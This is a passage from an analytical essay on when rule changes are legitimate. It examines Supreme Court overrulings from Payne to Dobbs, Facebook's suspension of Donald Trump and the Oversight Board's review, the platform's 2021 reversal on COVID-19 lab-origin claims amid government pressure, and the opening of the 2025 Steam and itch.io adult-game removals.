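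O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter joined the majority in *Payne*, and a year later they wrote the opinion that preserved *Roe*'s central holding. So at least some of the justices whom Marshall accused of using raw power treated precedent as a constraint when they had the votes to discard it.

When the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, the three dissenters, Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, repeated Marshall's charge. They wrote that the Court was reversing itself only "because the composition of this Court has changed." Clarence Thomas was the only justice from *Casey* still on the Court, and he voted to overrule *Roe* in both cases.

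Alito answers the dissenters' broader claim that the Court should almost never overrule a decision without a major change in law or facts, but he doesn't directly address the charge about the Court's membership. He asks whether the dissenters really think later judges had to wait half a century to overturn *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, even though it was wrong on the day the Court issued it. His other example is *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), which held that schools could not force children who were Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, three years after the Court had ruled the opposite. According to Alito, nothing had changed except that the Court had recognized its mistake.

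*Barnette* is good evidence against the dissenters' broad claim but only weakly rebuts the charge about membership. Two justices had joined the Court since 1940, but the new ruling would have had no majority without Hugo Black, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had voted for the first ruling and then changed their minds. When a judge changes position, an investigator can ask whether a good argument or pressure caused the change. In *Payne*, no justice who had heard *Booth* changed position.

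When the votes support Marshall's charge, the change of judges caused the new verdict, since the old judges would have given the old one. But the new verdict isn't necessarily worse. If new judges had overturned *Plessy* in 1900, their arrival would have been the whole explanation, and the country would have been better off.

The majority's reply has a different gap. A court does need some way to correct errors, and newcomers will often be the ones who notice them. But the judges who made the old ruling were confident too, and a future majority could restore *Roe* by announcing that *Dobbs* was egregiously wrong from the day it was decided. Requiring a special justification is a crude protection against this back-and-forth, because it makes the new judges point to something that colleagues who disagree with them about the merits could also recognize. They could point to real conflicts among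 lower court decisions, but not to their own strong conviction that their predecessors were wrong.

Presidents also choose justices partly for their expected votes. Donald Trump, who appointed three of the five justices in the *Dobbs* majority, said during his 2016 campaign that his appointees would overturn *Roe*. A president who picks a judge for an expected verdict doesn't need to threaten the judge afterwards. Checking only for pressure on sitting evaluators will therefore miss this kind of selection, whether the evaluators are judges or AI models chosen by a developer.

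### Overruling under fire

*Casey* gave a further reason for keeping *Roe*. As Alito summarizes it in *Dobbs*, the fear was that the public would see overruling such a famous and disputed decision "under fire" as a "surrender to political pressure" and lose respect for the Court. The pressure was real, since the federal government had asked the Court to overrule *Roe* five times in the preceding decade and asked again in *Casey*.

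Alito agreed that the public should be able to see that the Court decides on principle. But he thought judges should show this by explaining their decisions well, and that they have no authority to let "concern about the public's reaction to our work" affect the result.

His argument implies that pressure can influence judges even when they resist it. Suppose judges would overrule a precedent if nobody cared about it, but they keep it because a large campaign is demanding that they overrule it. The campaign has changed their verdict to the opposite of what the campaigners wanted. Judges unaffected by pressure would give the same verdict with or without the campaign.

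This proves that judges who keep a precedent are not necessarily acting independently, but it doesn't prove that the judges who overruled *Roe* were free from pressure. In May 2022 *Politico* published a leaked draft of the *Dobbs* opinion, and protesters gathered outside justices' homes. By June, whether a justice voted to keep *Roe* or overrule it, some people would have seen the vote as surrender.

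The *Casey* argument is stronger as a general policy than as a way to decide one case. A government that refuses to pay ransoms is still responding to kidnappers, but its response makes kidnapping less profitable. Similarly, a court known for not overruling under fire gives campaigners less reason to attack it. The policy works only if people believe the court will follow it, which is why the 1992 justices cared about appearances. But it gives the most protection to the most controversial decisions, including those that are wrong. Alito said that *Plessy* would still be law under such an approach. That seems overstated, because the 1992 justices would have allowed a court to overrule a decision under fire if it had an unusually strong reason.

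Alito wrote that if the Court did need some new development before it could reconsider *Roe*, the "most profound change" may be that *Casey* had failed to end the national dispute. This fits awkwardly with his view that public reaction is irrelevant, since it allows opponents to create a reason for overruling a decision by continuing to oppose it. But he offered the point only to answer the dissenters on their own terms, and the continuing dispute was fair evidence that the hope in 1992 that *Casey* would end it had been mistaken. The dissenters counted the controversy as a reason to keep *Roe*.

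### New rulings and old conduct

Pervis Payne committed his murders on 27 June 1987, twelve days after the Supreme Court decided *Booth*. At his sentencing, the grandmother of a three-year-old who survived the attack testified that the boy cried for his dead mother and sister, which was testimony that *Booth* barred. The Court then overruled *Booth*, judged the testimony under the new rule, and upheld the death sentence. Courts normally apply new rulings to past events in this way, unlike agencies issuing regulations.

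The leading criminal case is *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987). A year earlier, the Supreme Court had made it easier for defendants to show that a prosecutor had excluded Black jurors because of their race. Randall Griffith, a Black defendant whose prosecutor had removed four of the five Black candidates for his jury, was still appealing. The Court held that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that is not yet final, even if the rule is a clean break with the past. It reasoned that judges resolve actual disputes and may not announce a new rule in one case and then leave similar cases under the old one. Otherwise, two defendants in the same position would be subject to different rules because one's appeal happened to reach the Court first.

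*Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) applied much the same principle to civil cases. The Court had ruled in 1989 that states may not tax retired federal employees more heavily than their own retirees. Virginia had been doing so and refused to refund the tax it had collected before the ruling. The Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties in front of it, other courts must apply that rule in all cases still open, even to events that preceded the ruling and even if a party had relied on the old law, as Virginia had.

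An old theory holds that judges discover the law and don't make it, so an overruled decision was only ever a mistaken description of the law. This would reassure few people who had planned around the decision. But there is also a practical argument for applying new rulings to past conduct, which doesn't depend on the theory. If new rulings applied only to future conduct, a litigant who persuaded a court to correct its mistake would gain nothing, and fewer people would try.

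Prospective application therefore can't be a general condition of legitimacy, unless nearly every judicial correction is illegitimate. Prospective application suits legislatures and companies, which can choose a starting date for a rule without denying a winning party the benefit of the decision. The narrower principle that nobody should be punished for conduct that was lawful at the time does apply to courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion in *Dobbs*, said that states could not punish people for abortions performed before the decision. That principle didn't help Payne, because murder had already been a crime and only the rule about evidence had changed, although his lawyers may well have planned his defense around *Booth*.

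## Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and a penalty missing from the rules

In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump, and five months later it wrote the rule that set the length of his suspension.

On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes from the presidential election Trump had lost. At 4:21 pm, during the riot, Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home, repeated his unfounded claim of a stolen election, and added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it at 5:41 pm. At 6:07 pm he posted a statement about "great patriots" that ended "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed it eight minutes later and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next morning two Facebook executives announced that the block would continue "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks" (Rosen and Bickert, 2021,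 *Our Response to the Violence in Washington*).

The suspension was a sharp change. Facebook had previously removed five posts from Trump's page for breaking its rules, but it had not restricted the account for any of them.

On 21 January, the day after Joe Biden's inauguration, Facebook referred the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body of experts and civic leaders that it had set up in 2020 to make final decisions on some of its hardest content cases. Facebook must follow the Board's rulings on cases, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot overrule them. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it may reject them.

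### A justified suspension with no end date

In *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), issued on 5 May, the Oversight Board upheld the restrictions of 6 and 7 January because both posts praised people engaged in violence, which Facebook's rules prohibited, and because more violence was possible. But it rejected the suspension's indefinite length. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a set time, or disable it permanently. No published rule mentioned an indefinite suspension, and Facebook gave the Board no earlier example of one. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a defined penalty.

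The Board reached this result with a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects free expression. Legality requires rules clear enough that users know what is forbidden and enforcers know the limits of their discretion. Legitimate aim requires the restriction to serve a purpose listed in the treaty, such as protecting public order or the rights of others. Necessity and proportionality require the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim. The treaty binds states, not companies, but Facebook had endorsed United Nations principles on businesses' responsibility to respect human rights, and it told the Board that Article 19 had informed its decision.

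The Board had complained in an earlier case that Facebook's rule against praising dangerous people and organizations was unclear. But it thought the rule was clear enough here, since it plainly covered praise for rioters during a riot. The indefinite penalty failed the legality test because nobody could tell what would trigger such a penalty or end it.

To judge whether the suspension was proportionate, the Board considered six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to assessing incitement that experts wrote with UN support: the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how imminent the harm was. Trump was president, had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, and was posting while the violence continued. The Board said it could not conclusively assess his intentions but thought he knew or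 should have known that his posts risked legitimizing the violence.

In its finding on legality, the Board objected that discretion without criteria encourages selective use. Facebook could silence people whose speech had no link to harm, or delay action against people who were dangerous. A company can also end an open-ended suspension whenever it suits them. The Board objected even though Trump had notice that he could lose his accounts altogether, and the suspension left him a chance of returning that a permanent ban would not. Facebook's terms of service already allowed it to "suspend or permanently disable access" for a serious breach, and the Board quoted no limit on how long a suspension could last. The Board accepted that Facebook needed some discretion in an emergency, but by May the emergency of 7 January could no longer explain the missing end date.

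### The questions Facebook did not answer

Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included whether political officeholders or their staff had contacted the company about Trump's suspension, how it had dealt with other suspended politicians, and how far the design of its news feed had spread Trump's posts. Facebook variously replied that the Board did not reasonably need the information, that supplying it was not technically feasible, or that legal privilege, privacy or safety prevented it. The published decision doesn't specify which reason Facebook gave for which question.

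Facebook's refusal to answer isn't evidence that anyone called. But it left the legitimate-aim test incomplete, because a pretext doesn't count as a legitimate aim. The Board found in one sentence that Facebook's policy against praising violence had a legitimate aim. It did not establish why Facebook enforced that policy against Trump in January so much more severely than it had enforced its rules against him before.

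A riot in which five people died is a large change in the facts, and that is a good explanation for the suspension. A less flattering explanation is that a president about to leave office could do the company less harm. Facebook told the Board that a permanent ban might be appropriate partly because Trump was no longer president. The reason could be that the public has less need to hear from a private citizen, or that the company had less to fear from him. The Board recommended that Facebook give such decisions to specialist staff insulated from political and economic interference.

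In one of its answers, Facebook wrongly said that it had never applied its newsworthiness allowance, an exception for rule-breaking posts of public interest, to anything Trump posted. Later, while compiling records for its reply to the Board's recommendations, it found that it had applied the allowance to a 2019 rally video in which Trump mocked a man's weight. The company published the correction itself, in Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook* (2023), so the mistake was probably honest. But even an evaluator that answers in good faith can misremember how it used to apply its rules, and only a search of the old decisions revealed this error.

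### A rule written for a case already in hand

Facebook replied to the ruling on 4 June 2021. *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (Clegg, 2021), by the company's head of global affairs, announced a new protocol for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest. Facebook could bar them from posting for between one month and two years, depending on how severe the violation and the violence were, their record, and their influence over the people engaged in violence. Facebook gave Trump the maximum, counted from 7 January 2021.

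Clegg openly connected the rule to Trump. He accepted that the company had lacked adequate protocols for such events, and he wrote that the two-year period had to be long enough to deter "Mr. Trump and others".

Trump's representatives had already complained of retroactivity in their statement to the Board. They said that Facebook's appeal to the need for a peaceful transfer of power was an ad hoc rule, "non-existent until after the events that Facebook used to justify it". This objection was weak against the January restrictions, because the rule against praising violence was already in force. It is much stronger against the June penalty, because Facebook's standard restrictions ran from one to 30 days, and nobody who read the rules on 6 January could have learned that a post might lead to a two-year suspension.

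In Facebook's defence, its penalties for severe violations already included permanent removal, so the new rule provided a milder penalty than the worst Trump could have expected. Article 15 of the treaty that the Board relied on similarly forbids a criminal penalty heavier than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and a two-year suspension is lighter than permanent removal. Facebook also had to replace the indefinite suspension, which the Board had ruled out. A 30-day suspension would have run out in February, and a permanent ban would have given very little weight to voters' interest in hearing from a leading politician.

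It is debatable whether the Board ordered Facebook to write a new rule. The binding part of its decision required a defined penalty consistent with Facebook's rules and its treatment of other users, and Facebook could have met that requirement by choosing from its existing list of penalties. The Board only recommended publishing special rules for influential users. But the binding part also required the rules for severe violations to be clear, necessary and proportionate, and the Board said that creating such penalties was Facebook's job. A company that took this seriously could reasonably conclude that the existing list was inadequate.

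Fuller counted retroactive laws among King Rex's failures, but he accepted that they are sometimes the best way to fix an earlier failure. He imagined a statute that made marriages invalid without an official stamp and took effect when the state's printing press had broken down, so no stamps were available. A later statute validating those marriages would be retroactive but welcome. Facebook's protocol was a similar repair if Trump would otherwise have been banned permanently, but an added punishment if he would otherwise have been suspended for 30 days. Facebook told the Board that a permanent ban was still possible, but its earlier leniency towards Trump makes it hard to be sure that it would have imposed one.

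"Repair" seems the better description, since the conduct was already against the rules and the company had already reserved the right to a harsher penalty. The two-year figure is harder to defend. A rule-maker who knows whom a rule will affect can pick the result first and then write factors that lead to it, and the published factors and the protocol's trigger both read much like a description of 6 January. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Meta Reinstates Trump’s Facebook Account* criticizes the protocol for applying only once unrest or violence has begun. The protocol would not have covered Trump's post of 19 December 2020, which invited supporters to a protest on 6 January and promised that it "will be wild".

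One way to check a rule written for a known person is to see whether it is useful for other people. In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the ban but criticized the company for having no option between permanent removal and waiting for ordinary strikes to add up. It suggested that a long suspension with a fixed end might be fairer where there are mitigating factors. Facebook had created such a penalty for Trump five years earlier, but had limited it to public figures during unrest.

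### Return, candidacy and settlement

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021. The company had published much more before some of the later steps in the case than before others.

| Step | Published criteria | When the company published them |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite suspension, 7 January 2021 | None | – |
| Two-year term, 4 June 2021 | Severity and record, influence over those engaged in violence, severity of the violence | The same day |
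| Reinstatement, 25 January 2023 | Whether the risk to public safety had receded | June 2021 |
| End of special penalties, 12 July 2024 | A balance between political expression and serious risks to other rights | The same day |
| Settlement of Trump's lawsuit, January 2025 | None | – |

Meta's current page for the protocol, *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest* (2023), gives the launch date as 30 January 2023, perhaps because Meta reissued the text then. Someone who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that the company had set Trump's penalty a year and a half before the rule existed.

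Reinstatement has the best claim to legitimacy. Facebook had said in 2021 that it would consult experts and look at violence, restrictions on peaceful assembly and other signs of unrest. Meta (2023) announced in January that the risk had "sufficiently receded", after considering the 2022 midterm elections and expert assessments. The free-speech organization PEN America thought the decision appeared to rest on "a reasoned weighing of current threats". Facebook's criteria concerned the state of the country, not Trump's behaviour. A minority of the Board had wanted more, including evidence that he had stopped making the election-fraud claims that led to the suspension.

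Outsiders could see the criteria but little of how Meta had applied them. The Oversight Board, which had no part in the decision and learned of it the day before, asked for details of the risk assessment. It made a similar complaint about missing information after Meta revised its hateful conduct rules in 2025. In the Trump case, it also asked Meta to define its levels of severity. The protocol set suspensions of one month for most violations, six or twelve months for more serious ones and two years for severe ones, but it illustrated these levels with only one example, a link to a terrorist group's statement after an attack.

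Trump returned under tougher terms than other users. A new violation could bring a one-month restriction, or another two years if it was more serious. Facebook had announced these penalties in 2021, so he had ample warning. Meta also gave itself the power to limit the spread of posts that broke no rule but added to the kind of risk that had led to his suspension.

On 12 July 2024, the Friday before the Republican convention, Meta dropped the special penalties for Trump. It also revised the protocol published in Meta (2023), adding a clause that promised periodic reviews of whether such penalties were still appropriate. Meta did not specify in the clause how often the reviews would happen or what evidence would decide them. This was the second time the company had written a rule and applied it to Trump on the same day, though this time he benefited.

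NBC Miami quotes Clegg as saying that Americans should be able to hear from presidential nominees "on the same basis", and that the penalties "have not had to be deployed". Trump's clean record since his return is some evidence that he no longer needed a special deterrent, but we would expect the same record if the deterrent was working. Equal treatment of nominees is a serious reason, but Meta could have foreseen it when it imposed the penalties in 2023, because Trump was already running for president. By July 2024 he was about to become the nominee and might soon be president again, so Meta would have had reason to act that week whether it cared about fairness between candidates or feared retaliation.

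Trump had sued Facebook in July 2021, claiming that the suspension violated the First Amendment. The amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so he had to argue that officials had pressured Facebook into acting on their behalf. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed his similar suit against Twitter. Meta nevertheless settled in January 2025, nine days after Trump returned to office, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $25 million, including $22 million for his presidential library.

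Companies often settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them, and the sum was small for Meta. But the legal merits alone don't explain the payment very well, and Trump, who received it, now led the government that regulates the company. The settlement also ended the suit before any court had decided whether officials had pressured Facebook in January 2021. The Board had asked Facebook a similar question, which the company declined to answer.

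## Facebook's reversal on the laboratory-origin claim about COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, a month after suspending Trump, Facebook changed another rule and began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May. This time outsiders can compare the published reason with what executives told each other, because a congressional committee later obtained internal emails about the change.

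### From demotion to removal

Facebook already treated laboratory-origin claims as false in 2020. It demoted what it called "conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus", showing them to fewer people. According to Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), the company reserved removal for misinformation that "could contribute to imminent physical harm", such as false claims about cures. It used guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and others to update its list of claims to remove.

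The February change added the origin claim to that list. Rosen (2020) announced in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a blog post he kept updating, that Facebook had consulted the WHO and other health organizations and would remove more "debunked claims about the coronavirus and vaccines". These included claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", that vaccines didn't work, and that catching the disease was safer than getting the vaccine. Facebook began enforcing the change immediately and could remove accounts that repeatedly shared the listed claims.

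"Man-made" could mean that scientists engineered the virus or that a natural virus they were studying escaped from their laboratory. When the rule ended in May, a Facebook representative did not specify whether it had covered posts that alleged an escape but no tampering. In their own emails, staff called it a rule against the "Wuhan lab leak theory".

The ambiguity matters because "debunked" was a fair description of the engineering theory at the time but overstated the weaker evidence against a laboratory leak. In an April 2020 statement, US intelligence agencies endorsed the broad scientific consensus that the virus was not man-made or genetically modified, but said they were still examining whether the outbreak had begun with a laboratory accident. On 9 February 2021, the day after Facebook's announcement, members of a WHO mission in Wuhan called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely",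 but within days the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open.

Even for the engineering theory, the published reason is incomplete. It explains why Facebook thought the claim was false, but the company already thought so in 2020, when it only demoted the claim. Removal was supposed to require a risk of physical harm. Someone who believes that vaccines are toxic may refuse one, but Rosen did not explain how a belief about where the virus came from would hurt anybody. He could have argued, for instance, that the claim might encourage attacks on people of Asian descent.

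In the meantime, Joe Biden had taken office on 20 January. His campaign had published an open letter criticizing Facebook in June 2020. On the third day of his administration, a White House official asked Twitter to remove a tweet by the anti-vaccine campaigner Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The country was also starting the largest vaccination campaign in its history, which gave officials a serious reason to care what people read about COVID-19.

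### The reversal in May

On 26 May Rosen added a short update announcing that Facebook would no longer remove the claim. He cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultation with public health experts.

No investigation had found that the virus was man-made. But in mid-May eighteen scientists had published a letter in the journal *Science* arguing that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover were both still viable explanations. A few days before the reversal, journalists citing US intelligence reported that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sought hospital care in November 2019. Fortune (2021) noted that questions about the virus's origin had become more pronounced that week. On 26 May, the day of the reversal, Biden announced that he had told the intelligence agencies to redouble their efforts to find the origin. Facebook's announcement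 followed shortly afterwards, according to KTVZ's *Facebook will no longer remove claims that Covid-19 was man-made*.

This was a decent reason to stop removing posts. A company needs much less evidence to allow a claim than to endorse it, and serious dispute among informed people is usually enough. But most of the new material concerned an accidental laboratory leak, and even prominent supporters of that theory tended to dismiss the idea of an engineered weapon. So it is hard to justify both the February rule and the May reversal on the same reading of "man-made". If the term covered only engineering, the evidence supported Facebook's judgment in February that the claim was false, and little had changed by May. If it also covered a leak, the May reversal was well founded but the February rule had gone too far.

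In the update, Facebook promised only to end removals, so it could go back to labeling and demoting posts that made the claim. The company was not relaxing its approach to misinformation in general, since on the same day it announced tougher penalties for people who repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

### What the emails add

*The Censorship-Industrial Complex*, an interim staff report published by the House Judiciary Committee on 1 May 2024, made the emails public. The committee had a Republican majority and was investigating a Democratic administration six months before a presidential election. It had subpoenaed the companies and threatened to hold Mark Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress.

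In early June 2021, a Facebook employee told Zuckerberg that the company had started removing the laboratory-origin claim "in response to public pressure and tense conversations with the new Administration". Zuckerberg had asked for a review later in the year to decide whether to return to demotion and labels. The employee called the result "ultimately a bad outcome". Zuckerberg replied that when Facebook compromised its standards "due to pressure from an administration in either direction", it would often regret it later. A member of the content moderation team forwarded his reply to colleagues, hoping it would help them resist other departments.

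On 14 July Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, asked why Facebook had removed the claim when it could have demoted or labeled it. The public announcement had not explained that part of the February decision. According to National Review, the vice president of content policy replied, "We were under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and said that removing the claim had been part of the "more" package and that "[w]e shouldn't have done it."

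These messages are strong evidence that pressure contributed. The people who wrote them were in a position to know and were writing to their superiors, not to the public. But they were also explaining a decision that had turned out badly, and blaming a government is more comfortable than blaming one's own judgment. By July, Facebook also had a reason to blame the White House publicly. The Washington Times (2024) reports that executives were furious about being accused of responsibility for COVID-19 deaths, and that Zuckerberg suggested revealing that the White House had "put pressure on us to censor the lab leak theory".

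The committee's staff gave the White House more of the blame than the emails support. They repeatedly quoted the phrase about "tense conversations" without the "public pressure" that comes before it, and gave the full phrase only in a footnote. Their headline finding, that companies changed their policies "Because of Biden White House Pressure", also leaves out the vice president's "and others". Journalists, researchers and members of Congress had been criticizing Facebook too.

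The committee's account of the February change contains no message in which a White House official asks Facebook to remove origin claims. The White House messages it quotes from that spring are about vaccines. The committee's staff wrote that Facebook acted "preemptively" and "did not know exactly what to censor to appease the Biden White House". The account doesn't include what the WHO told Facebook or any record of what made the early conversations tense. But a company briefing note from March shows that Facebook had been discussing misinformation for about a year, first with Biden's campaign, then with his transition team and then with his administration.

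The committee's staff attributed the May reversal to Facebook's realization that the White House cared mainly about vaccines. This is plausible, but the reason given in the email they cite is the "renewed debate on the topic", which showed that the issue was no longer settled.

Zuckerberg wrote about the subject again in a letter to the committee in August 2024. According to The Hill, he regretted not being more outspoken about "government pressure" to take down COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. Tom Emmer, a senior Republican in the House, said the letter left "no room for doubt" of an intentional assault on free speech. But Zuckerberg also wrote that the decisions were ultimately Facebook's own. He didn't mention the origin rule by name, although he repeated almost word for word his June 2021 remark about pressure "in either direction". The letter adds little to the emails as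 evidence, because Zuckerberg wrote it three years later, to a committee that had threatened him and shortly before an election its party might win.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials may not get around the First Amendment by forcing a private company to suppress speech for them. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed ones, and the Court treated the notices as "thinly veiled threats".

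Officials may still criticize a company and try to change its mind. Judges therefore have to distinguish persuasion from coercion, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have found this difficult. Several appeals courts consider the official's choice of words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

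The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who had run New York's financial regulator. She allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be "less interested" in punishing its violations if it stopped doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights. All nine justices held that this would be unconstitutional. The case had not yet reached trial, so the justices assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and left the NRA to prove them later, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* observes that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote approvingly of the four-factor test, in which no single factor is decisive. An offer of leniency may look innocent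 when a judge considers it apart from a demand, and the appeals court erred, according to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, by assessing each allegation in isolation.

These factors don't settle what happened to Facebook before 8 February. The White House certainly had power over the company, and Facebook did change its rule. But nobody has published the words officials used in the "tense conversations", so a judge couldn't assess their tone or whether they mentioned consequences.

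The legal question also differs from the criterion of evidence over pressure, because a court considers what the official did, while the criterion concerns the rule-maker's motive. If a company guesses what a new president wants and changes its rule before anyone asks, no official has coerced it, but its reason is still unrelated to whether the new rule is better. Conversely, an official might illegally threaten a company that was about to change its rule anyway.

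### A lawsuit that ended without an answer

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in 2022 for allegedly pressuring platforms into suppressing speech. A district judge ordered the officials to stop, and an appeals court upheld a narrower order. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the order they wanted.

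Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the majority opinion. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something a particular official did. Past restrictions counted only as evidence of that risk. To link a past restriction to the government, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed the platform about a topic before it restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Barrett thought most of the plaintiffs couldn't show this, and that by 2022 the officials had largely stopped pressing the platforms. In a footnote, she declined to decide whether the appeals court had used the right test for coercion.

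So the decision doesn't clear the officials. Barrett accepted that they had "played a role in at least some" moderation choices. She allowed that platforms might still be enforcing policies they had first adopted under government pressure, but an order against the officials wouldn't make the platforms drop those policies. This limit on what courts can fix is sensible, but it means that a rule can remain in force after the pressure that produced it has ended, when a court has no one left to restrain.

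Barrett made one claim relevant to the origin rule when she wrote, as evidence that platforms acted independently, that Facebook had announced its expanded COVID-19 policies in early February 2021 "before White House officials began communicating with the platform". This is hard to reconcile with the email to Zuckerberg, which she did not discuss. Both could be true if the tense conversations were with the transition team or with officials outside the White House. If not, the majority probably had the sequence wrong, although its reasoning about the plaintiffs did not depend on the origin claim.

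Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". He argued that Jill Hines, a health activist whose vaccine posts Facebook had restricted, had standing because her treatment was a predictable effect of the White House campaign. He took this standard from the census case, in which New York could sue without identifying which households would ignore the form because of the citizenship question. He then compared the White House's conduct with that in *Vullo*, based on the officials' authority, what they said and how Facebook reacted.

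Alito pointed out that the government had authority over Facebook, which depended on a federal law shielding it from liability for users' posts, feared antitrust action, and needed American diplomats to protect its transfers of data from Europe. He cited an adviser's warning in March 2021 that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it", and a press secretary who called for less misinformation while noting that Biden supported antitrust enforcement. Facebook had responded by apologizing and promising to do better. The government replied that officials may speak forcefully about a public health emergency, and that Facebook had refused some of their requests. Alito thought the refusals proved little, because a company can give in repeatedly without granting every request.

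His case for coercion over vaccine posts is considerable, but it doesn't apply to the February rule because the threats he identified all came later. He discussed the origin claim only in a footnote, where he quoted the email to Zuckerberg and replaced "public pressure and" with an ellipsis.

The lawsuit continued after the ruling until the parties settled it in March 2026. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) reports that the settlement binds the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It doesn't bind the White House, whose staff wrote the angriest emails. For ten years, the three agencies may not threaten five platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, according to Particle News. The settlement covers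 only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the official accounts of the two states. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong.

In the settlement, the government admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge made no finding of any. Yet Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, announced in his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government had censored Americans. By then the defendant was Trump's administration, whose spokesman told The Daily Signal that Biden's pressure campaign had been "one of the most egregious acts of corruption" of his presidency. Because both sides wanted the same story told, their agreement is poor evidence that the story is right.

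### February and May against the five criteria

The February rule barely meets the formal criteria. Nobody disputes that Facebook's executives had the authority to adopt it, and the company published a dated text. But it did so as enforcement began, so users got no notice period. The announcement did not exempt existing posts or specify whether earlier posts counted towards removing an account, so it is unclear how far the rule applied to past conduct.

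The reason Facebook stated seems at least partly sincere, since executives probably believed the claim was false and may well have consulted the WHO about it. But that reason supported the demotion Facebook already practiced, not a harsher penalty. Facebook's own staff attributed the harsher penalty to pressure, which the company didn't mention publicly. No new evidence that the claim was false or dangerous explains the timing either. The February change therefore very likely fails the fifth criterion, although the emails can't show how much of the pressure came from the White House.

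Facebook handled the reversal better than the original ban. The reversal had a date and a responsible executive, and because it lifted a restriction, it did not harm anyone by surprise. The update did not mention restoring removed posts or cancelling penalties, which would have mattered to people who had lost accounts. Facebook's public reason also matches the one its employee gave Zuckerberg privately a few days later, and outsiders rarely get better evidence that a stated reason is not a pretext.

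It is less clear that evidence alone moved the company in May. Biden had just treated the origin of the virus as an open question. His order gave Facebook evidence that the government's own analysts hadn't settled the matter, but it also let the company change its position at little political risk. Facebook would probably have made the same announcement that day whether it was following the science or the president, and the emails don't show which it was following. Zuckerberg's request for a later review does suggest that he had doubts about the rule before the politics changed.

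Alito pointed out that the FBI and the Energy Department have since judged the leak theory probably correct. Other intelligence agencies disagreed. If the theory is right, Facebook's removals did more damage, because they suppressed a true explanation during a pandemic. But Facebook would still have tightened its rule in February 2021, for the reasons its staff described, even if investigators had later traced the virus to a farmed animal.

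## Steam, itch.io and YouTube under pressure from payment companies and advertisers

Facebook's staff said only in private emails that pressure was behind the laboratory-origin rule. In July 2025 two online stores for computer games, Steam and itch.io, removed or hid adult games and said publicly that payment companies were the reason. Their statements largely settle why they acted, but it is much harder to tell who wrote the rule they were enforcing.

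### A letter to the payment companies

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game that depicted rape and incest. In April 2025, its developers withdrew it from Steam, Valve's game store, after protests. Itch.io, a much smaller marketplace for independent games, banned it. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls in the media, then claimed that the two stores hosted hundreds of similar games. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* traces that number to tags users had attached to games. Collective Shout's co-signers did not answer when 404 Media asked whether they had tried to verify the number.

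NCOSE, an American ally of Collective Shout, reports in *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam* that the campaign's supporters first wrote to Steam, which did not act. On 26 May Collective Shout turned to the payment companies, which received 1,067 emails and did not act either. On 10 July it published an open letter asking them to suspend all transactions on Steam and itch.io until the stores changed, and within a week Valve was removing games from Steam.

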